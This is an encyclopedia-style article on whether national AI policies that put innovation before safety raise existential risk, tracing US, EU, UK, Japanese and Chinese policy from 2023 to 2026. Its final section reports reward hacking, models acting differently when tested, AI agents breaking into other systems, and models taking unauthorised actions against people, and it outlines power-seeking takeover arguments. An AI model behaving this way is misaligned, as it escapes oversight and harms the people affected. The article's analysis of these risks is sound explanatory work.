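# Existential risk from putting AI innovation before safety in national policy

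## The argument and its terms

An innovation-first AI policy is a national policy that puts the speed of AI development ahead of safety when the two conflict. Critics argue that such policies raise the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Defenders reply that the danger is remote, that rules would do little about it, or that a country doesn't make the world safer by holding back its own developers. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank credited the statement with catching the attention of leaders around the world. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to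 talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", in which developers build and release first and the law deals with any harm afterwards. The opposite approach, the precautionary principle, requires developers to show that a product is safe before releasing it.

### Existential and global catastrophe

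An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified disasters by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person up to "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable up to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential catastrophes are both pan-generational and crushing.

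Defining existential risk as extinction alone would be too narrow. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists outcomes that would be similarly bad even if people survived, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, and allows that people could lose control of their future gradually, without a great disaster. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), likewise distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it fails. The U.S. Code (2022), however, defines "existential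 risk" only as the potential for human extinction, so a federal assessment that follows the statute would have to classify a permanent world dictatorship as a different kind of risk.

A global catastrophe is worldwide harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, says that the related term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that such a risk involves roughly several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, and counts existential risk as a subset. It is clearer to separate global catastrophes from existential ones by whether humanity could recover. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity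 and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is the larger one. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and humanity could use that time only if some people survived.

Whether a catastrophe is existential therefore depends on whether it is permanent, which nobody can observe in advance. As Greaves points out, a person living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that the regime would last. One can still estimate the chance that it would, and making the takeover less likely still reduces existential risk. Researchers draw the same distinction when they study loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies the label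 "strict" only to cases whose harm nobody can contain, notably extinction, and treats the others as bounded. By this standard, a cyberattack by a runaway AI system that kills thousands of people is grave, and perhaps evidence about how something worse might begin, but it is not an existential catastrophe.

Official documents do not always separate catastrophic risks from existential ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts, has a single category for "catastrophic and existential risks", which it describes as widespread, difficult to reverse and potentially threatening to humanity's survival. A rating of the whole category gives little information about the likelihood of extinction.

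Bostrom's scheme poses a difficulty for advocates of caution because it counts permanent stagnation as a class of existential catastrophe. In this class, humanity survives but never develops its technology to anywhere near what is possible, and one cause he mentions is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A restriction on AI that nobody could ever lift might therefore belong in the same category as an AI disaster, though a pause of some years would not.

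### Frontier AI, alignment and safeguards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many different kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in nearly the same way. It is a review of the science that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped guide. The World Internet Conference also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. Lawmakers, however, have to base a rule on something an inspector can measure. A law that required licences only for the largest training runs would miss a dangerous model that took little computing power to train.

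Safeguards here are any measures that lower the chance of serious harm from an AI system, such as testing, alignment work, security against theft, monitoring, and limits on use. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues instead defines them as measures *intended* to prevent harm. A reporting duty that produces paperwork but leaves the models unchanged could meet that definition, but it cannot support any claim about risk.

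Alignment, one of these safeguards, means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. It is not enough by itself, because a perfectly aligned system could still help a user who wants to kill people.

### What makes a policy innovation-first

Almost every government professes both innovation and safety, so its slogans are weak evidence of which one it puts first. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, said in a June 2023 speech setting out goals for new AI legislation that "innovation must be our North Star". Britain's "pro-innovation approach" relies on existing regulators to apply a common set of principles, according to the OECD's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2026). DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports that Emmanuel Macron promised at the Paris summit that Europe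 would simplify its rules. But the European Union's AI Act, which requires risk assessments and audits for advanced models, remained law. Vance himself said, according to Computer Weekly, that a light touch does not mean throwing out all safety concerns.

A better test is what a government does when speed and safety conflict. Suppose a developer wants to release a model in March, but a proper test of whether it would help someone build a biological weapon will last until June. If the government has the power to delay the release until June and uses it, it has put safety first on that question. If it waives the test, postpones the law that would require it, or leaves the choice to the developer, its policy is innovation-first, whatever its ministers say. Leaving the choice to the developer is included because the safeguard then lasts only as long as the developer thinks it worth the delay.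 NPR's *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation* (2026) noted a recent shift in the American administration's rhetoric, but a change of tone does not meet this test until a safeguard takes priority over speed. A government can also meet the test in part, for example by putting safety first on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A country can put innovation first and still have rules that apply to AI. Frank observes that American laws on securities, aviation and children's privacy still apply when an algorithm is involved, and a country can keep all of them in force without requiring any developer to test a frontier model. Missing rules also don't prove that a government has chosen speed. The World Internet Conference examined the preparedness of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for matters such as incident reporting and the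 control of deployment. Some of those gaps may reflect a shortage of staff and expertise rather than a decision.

Promoting the use of existing systems is also a separate matter. In 2025 the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, described a turn away from existential risk in which governments invested in research and data centres, adopted national mandates for AI use, and proposed to slow or prevent further regulation. Only the proposals on regulation are innovation-first in themselves. A hospital that adopts an existing model affects how a laboratory trains the next one only by helping to pay for it.

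The hardest policy to classify is one that funds safety research but imposes no binding rules. It is still innovation-first, because developers don't have to use a new safeguard that would slow them down. Yet the research may well make safeguards better or cheaper, and developers may adopt them voluntarily. Any estimate of the policy's effect on existential risk should include that benefit.

### Three test cases

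A state might subsidise AI companies heavily and also license the largest training runs. The subsidies speed up development, but whether the policy is innovation-first depends on how officials use the licence. It is innovation-first if they quickly approve every application, but not if they can refuse or delay a training run on safety grounds and sometimes do. The European Union resembles the stricter version of this state in one respect, since it combines talk of competitiveness with legal duties on developers of frontier models, including a duty to report incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of that duty is uncertain, and a duty with a large gap may fail to constrain developers when safety and innovation conflict. The definition covers only one way of raising existential risk, so a state that falls outside it may still raise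 the risk through its subsidies.

A state might hurry AI into its schools, ministries and factories while limiting frontier training. This policy is not innovation-first either, because it puts safety first where developers create new capabilities. Whether it is a safe policy depends on which kind of catastrophe one fears. Someone worried about suddenly losing control of a powerful new system will approve of it, but on Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, rapid adoption could itself be part of the danger. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues includes a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that human control gradually weakens.

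The last case is a country with no frontier developer. If its government puts innovation first, no frontier model loses a safeguard, because none is being developed there. The country's stance may still matter through trade, if it makes access to its market conditional on safety tests or supplies something that developers need. It may also matter if other legislatures copy its laws, or through diplomacy. Singapore is a plausible example of diplomacy. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *Singapore Consensus 2026* for an international exchange on AI safety, whose steering committee included an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and researchers from Chinese and North American universities. However, the contributors spoke only for themselves, and bringing experts together does not by itself change what a laboratory does. For most countries of this kind, an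 innovation-first policy probably has almost no effect on existential risk.

### The five premises

The case against innovation-first policy needs five premises:

(1) Frontier AI with inadequate safeguards could cause an existential catastrophe.

(2) Competition leads developers to provide too few safeguards.

(3) Public rules could reduce the shortfall, and innovation-first policy forgoes them.

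(4) Later correction may come too late.

(5) Innovation-first policy does not lower existential risk as much in other ways.

Therefore innovation-first policy raises existential risk on balance.

"Too few" in premise 2 means fewer than developers would provide if they bore all the losses from a disaster. According to Bengio and colleagues, they bear only part of them, and no company could pay damages for an existential catastrophe. Premise 3 claims both that innovation-first policy forgoes rules and that those rules would have worked, and a critic can accept the first claim while doubting the second. The argument needs premise 4 because a government that could always add the rules later would lose little by waiting. This premise relates to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before there is enough evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

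Premises 1 to 4 imply only that the policy raises the risk in one respect. A policy can do that and still lower the risk overall, as a medicine with a dangerous side effect can lengthen lives. Premise 5 rules out that possibility. The words "could" and "may" are also imprecise. Something with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening could happen, but an increase in risk of that size would be easy to outweigh. So anyone making the argument needs to give at least a rough estimate of how much risk the forgone rules would remove.

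### A comparison of two probabilities

Existential risk in the conclusion means the probability of an existential catastrophe. (The phrase can also mean a thing that might cause one, as when people call AI "an existential risk".) Let *R*₁ be that probability if a given government follows an innovation-first policy, and *R*₂ the probability if the same government, in the same world, lets safety prevail where the two conflict. Then

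*R*₁ − *R*₂ = *a* − *b*,

where *a* is the risk that the forgone rules would have removed and *b* is the risk that the innovation-first policy removes in other ways. Premises 1 to 4 give reasons to think *a* greater than zero, premise 5 states that *b* is smaller than *a*, and the conclusion is that *R*₁ is greater than *R*₂.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether an innovation-first policy makes catastrophe more likely than the alternative would, not on how likely catastrophe is overall. If, to use invented figures, the probability is 0.3% under an innovation-first policy and 0.2% under the alternative, the conclusion is true, even though humanity will almost certainly survive either way. If the figures are instead 30% and 35%, because restraint in one country hands the technology to somebody more reckless, the conclusion is false. A person who cites a high estimate of the danger from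 AI has not yet given a value for *a* or *b*.

No one can calculate these probabilities from past cases. Bostrom treats probability here as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the present evidence. In his example, one can judge an empty cave unsafe to enter because a lion might live there. He also warns against very small estimates, and this applies to both *a* and *b*. If an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably far greater, and most of the real risk may come from that possibility.

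A small difference might still matter a great deal. Bostrom supposes that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up, and Greaves notes that early extinction would not be enormously bad under some theories of population ethics. The five-premise argument does not depend on how bad extinction would be, since its conclusion concerns only how likely a catastrophe is. The number of future lives also favors neither side of the dispute, because it multiplies both *a* and *b*.

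### Which premise each camp denies

Grouping opinions by which premise each camp denies is more useful than grouping them by how much AI progress people expect, because two people can share a forecast and disagree about policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) groups them by expected progress, and suggests that people who expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might want a revolutionary approach to regulation.

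Sceptics about AI catastrophe, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, deny premise 1 because they see no reason why a machine would want to preserve itself unless someone built it to. Believers in market discipline, whose view the essay *Radical Optionality* summarises as "let the market handle it", deny premise 2. Opponents of regulation, including a 2026 opinion writer in the Washington Examiner who calls the retreat from a light touch an overcorrection, deny the part of premise 3 that says rules would help. Supporters of voluntary oversight doubt another part of premise 3, that the shortfall calls for compulsion. Google's Kent Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposes voluntary audits under an industry-backed body with federal oversight. Those who would deal with present harms first implicitly deny premise 4, at least for now. For example,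 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomes the turn to more urgent risks but asks policymakers to keep studying the existential one. Advocates of national leadership in AI deny premise 5 because they think a rival's victory is the greater danger. People who expect faster growth and better technology to protect humanity from other threats also deny it, and both groups can still accept premises 1 to 4.

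## What governments have put first, 2023 to 2026

### Bletchley and the Biden order

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and promised to study the risks together. The Declaration placed no duty on any company. The more lasting results were the AI Safety Institute that Britain set up to test frontier models, a US counterpart announced the same week, and a review the governments commissioned, which became the International AI Safety Report.

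Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president could cancel without asking Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles, with safety and security first and responsible innovation second. It also defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model stayed in the class even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

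Biden's executive order on AI consisted mainly of directions to federal bodies, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The main duty on developers applied to companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. Cloud providers had to report some foreign customers. Otherwise, Biden relied on voluntary commitments, which fifteen leading companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

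The Biden order only partly put safety ahead of speed. A developer whose tests revealed a serious danger had to report the results but could still release the model, because the order gave no official the power to delay it. The federal government had never had a licensing system for AI models, so when it dropped the reporting requirement in 2025, it gave up less than the rhetoric on both sides suggests.

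### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of its economy, its security and human well-being (Federal Register, 2025). Officials had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Until those changes were final, they had to grant every available exemption. The order bound only federal agencies, but it is about as clear a case of innovation-first policy as one could find, because it required them to put AI development ahead of existing safeguards that obstructed it.

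JD Vance took the same position abroad in his speech on AI opportunity at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. In June, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity that doesn't contain the word "safety". Neither the speech nor the G7 statement imposed any requirements, so both are weak evidence of policy.

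The safety institutes changed their names in the same months. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The American body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, which expects Congress to ask how changes of leadership and staff have affected the body's capacity and independence. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. If the shift is real, it matters for existential risk, because protecting a model from outside attack does not by itself keep it under its developer's control. An institute can still do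 safety work under a new name, however. In July 2026 the British institute was still testing new American models, and it caught two of them taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is harder to classify. Most of it aims to speed up development through fewer regulations, quicker permits for data centres and support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But it also recommends research into interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and controlling AI systems. It calls for the renamed American institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from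 suppliers that screen their orders.

The Plan is innovation-first on frontier development because it does not require developers to test models or hold them back. Its risk measures still count towards *b*, the risk that the policy removes in other ways. DNA screening could stop someone from building a biological weapon whichever model helped design it, including an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. But it would do nothing against an AI system that escapes control by hacking.

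### State laws and the attempt to override them

With no federal duty in place, some American states wrote their own. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has bound the largest frontier developers since January 2026. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell a state office about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, a concern that Washington had dropped. The heaviest duties apply to firms with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, for which the maximum fine of a million dollars per violation is small. Officials cannot use SB 53 to stop a release. New York's RAISE Act, with similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois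 also has a frontier law, SB 315.

In December 2025 Trump moved against state AI laws with Executive Order 14365. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), he wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of fifty different ones, and until Congress passed it he wanted his administration to check the most onerous state laws. The order uses several instruments:

- The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
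- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws.
- States on that list would lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows, and agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting standard that would displace conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law on deception overrides them.
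- White House advisers had to draft a bill that would pre-empt state laws, meaning that it would override them.

The order exempts some subjects from the proposed bill, including child safety and a state's own use of AI. Catastrophic risk is not one of the exempt subjects, though officials may add others. The exemptions apply only to the bill, so they don't limit the task force.

There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, since a company that faces fifty sets of rules may spend its effort on paperwork, and a national law could be as strict as California's. But the order targeted state laws before there was a national law to replace them. If it had worked as intended, developers would have had no binding safety duties until Congress acted.

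In practice it has achieved much less. The law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* notes that an executive order cannot pre-empt state law by itself, because only federal law does that and Congress passed no AI framework in 2025. The administration, which is targeting SB 53, must instead persuade judges, using constitutional theories that Manatt considers fragile or untested. The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. By June, Commerce had not delivered its evaluation and the Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The task force had by then claimed one success, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block that law in April, and the Justice Department had joined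 the case two weeks later. Colorado's law has little to do with existential risk, so the attack on state laws may not yet have removed any important safeguard against it.

The push for pre-emption then moved to Congress. AGORA's entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a legislative proposal that would override state laws without creating a new regulator. In June, a bipartisan group in the House proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Neither proposal has become law.

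### Europe, Britain, Japan and China

The European Union has the strongest binding rules on frontier developers. Its AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission therefore has the powers that a safety-first government needs, but it has held them for only a few months, which is too short a time to judge whether it would use them against a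 major release.

The Union has also loosened its policy in two ways. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation. Later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications that has since postponed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems until December 2027 or later. The Act applies that term to uses such as sorting job applicants or assessing credit, so the delay doesn't change the duties on frontier models. The loss of the liability directive is probably more relevant to existential risk, because liability is one way to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause.

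Britain has no law on frontier AI models. In July 2024 its new Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has yet to introduce a bill. The AI Security Institute can test models only with the companies' consent. Britain's policy on frontier models is innovation-first because the government has repeatedly postponed the law it promised.

Japan openly chose to promote AI. Its AI promotion law of May 2025 sets up a government headquarters for AI strategy and calls for companies to cooperate with official policy, but carries no penalties. The government can investigate serious cases and give advice. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* also favors an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. It has no more legal force than the G7 statement.

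China both promotes and regulates AI. In August 2025 its government published the "AI Plus" plan for spreading the technology through the economy. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules since August 2023. Many must pass a security assessment and register before they launch, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Chinese developers therefore face a stricter check before a public release than American ones do. But the assessment deals largely with what a service may say, including on politics, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. These rules are poor evidence of whether the Chinese government would delay a release over the risk of losing control of an AI system.

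### The partial return of oversight in the United States

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration was worried about what new AI models could do to computer networks. In April the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House prepared an executive order and invited the heads of AI companies to the signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

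Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

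Biden's order defined dangerous models as those that could help with weapons, be used in cyberattacks or evade human control. Trump's order defines them only by cyber ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or that deceived its overseers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers might not take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the danger.

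Other parts of the order are binding, but they apply to government. The order required agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and help hospitals, banks and utilities get better defensive tools, and it required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents these measures as a way to protect infrastructure while keeping American leadership. They could reduce the damage from an AI-assisted attack without slowing any developer, which counts in favour of the administration's policy.

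Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and presented it to the large AI companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Nolan's account of its contents comes from people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and the developer's own staff would have limited access during the review. If the reports are right, this limit goes further than many earlier proposals, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

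Groups that agree on little else objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Its signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing a law.

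### A voluntary scheme with compulsion behind it

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls legally limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, but in this case they made the models unavailable to the public altogether. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for the restriction. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of R Street, who wants far less regulation than the Center does, also described the arrangement to Nolan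 as de facto licensing.

If they are right, the United States is no longer simply innovation-first. Its government withdrew two models after finding a danger in them, and delayed a third by asking. On cyber risk, it seems to have put security ahead of speed. Three things limit this conclusion, however. Nobody outside the administration knows the standard a model has to meet, so developers can't build safeguards to satisfy it. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's separate designation as a "supply chain risk", which makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. All the known cases arose from concern about hacking or national security, so they give little reason to expect the government to intervene over a model that was poorly aligned but harmless in the hands of hackers.

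Discretion was arguably an advantage in June 2026, because the technology was changing every few months and officials could act on a new danger before a legislature had defined it. But a safeguard that depends on the judgement of a few officials disappears when they change their minds, and the same administration had spent the previous year removing safeguards.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

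After a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page text with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it, and an independent board committee should oversee all three. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the event but did not sign.

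The Accord covers more of the relevant dangers than the June order does, because it mentions alignment and biology. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). As reported, none of the four layers obliges a company to hold back a model that fails its audit. The Accord therefore leaves the final choice between speed and safety with the developer, and a policy that rests on it puts innovation first.

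It could still change what developers do. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a legal commentary, observes that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A firm that skipped its promised audit might then find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. The commentary also explains Executive Order 14434, issued the same day, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes nothing on private parties, but it asked for a draft of a new legal definition by late November. If Congress adopted a changed definition, it could alter which products existing laws cover.

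On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. Trump gave the force the task of coordinating federal work so that America keeps its lead (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz), an aim that safety may serve or hinder.

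The Accord acquired dates on 3 December, when members of the task force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026 each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for controls that keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027 minimum internal standards for those controls are in place.
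- By the same day the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

### The new Congress

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Many of the winners want binding rules on AI. The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own system (Associated Press, *Beyond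 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 4 December 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The bill most relevant to loss of control is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan is reworking it, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

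Any such bill has to get past the president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects Trump to veto heavy regulation and sees an opening for a light-touch law. A veto would be hard to override. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 representatives and 11 senators from outside their party. Some Republicans may join them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to follow a risk management framework, and a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has formed in the House. But the Associated Press notes that lawmakers have not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should pre-empt state laws.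 If a federal law pre-empted SB 53 and replaced it with weaker rules, American developers would have fewer binding duties than they do now.

### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Main measures | What they ask of frontier developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Executive Order 14409; White House Accord | Up to 30 days' government access before release to partners; internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None; Commerce has used export controls to withdraw particular models |
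| California | SB 53 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, report on new models and critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Binding, with fines |
| New York | RAISE Act | Duties similar to California's | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act | Test models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | Binding, with fines and a power to withdraw models |
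| United Kingdom | No frontier law | Give the AI Security Institute access for testing | None |
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 | Cooperate with government policy | A duty without penalties |
| China | Rules on generative AI services and content labels | Security assessment and registration for many public services; label AI-generated content | Binding for services to the public |

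## How weak safeguards could lead to an existential catastrophe

Premise 1 is that frontier AI with inadequate safeguards could cause an existential catastrophe. Testing it requires tracing each step from a missing safeguard to a loss from which humanity never recovers. Researchers worry mainly about four routes: AI systems escape human control, people use AI for biological or cyber attacks, institutions come to depend on AI until people lose influence over them, or fear of a rival's lead in AI provokes a war. A route can be no more likely than its least likely step. If a disaster needs five steps and each has an even chance of following the last, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance of happening, so a detailed and gripping scenario may still be improbable.

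### Loss of control of misaligned systems

The safeguards that matter most here are alignment, and the monitoring and containment that would catch a failure of alignment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the best-known version of the argument, which comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It says that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals.
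2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it, because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour and the reward may differ from what they want. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Misalignment in newer systems can be hard to detect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the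 safety group Apollo Research, states that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. One reason is that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

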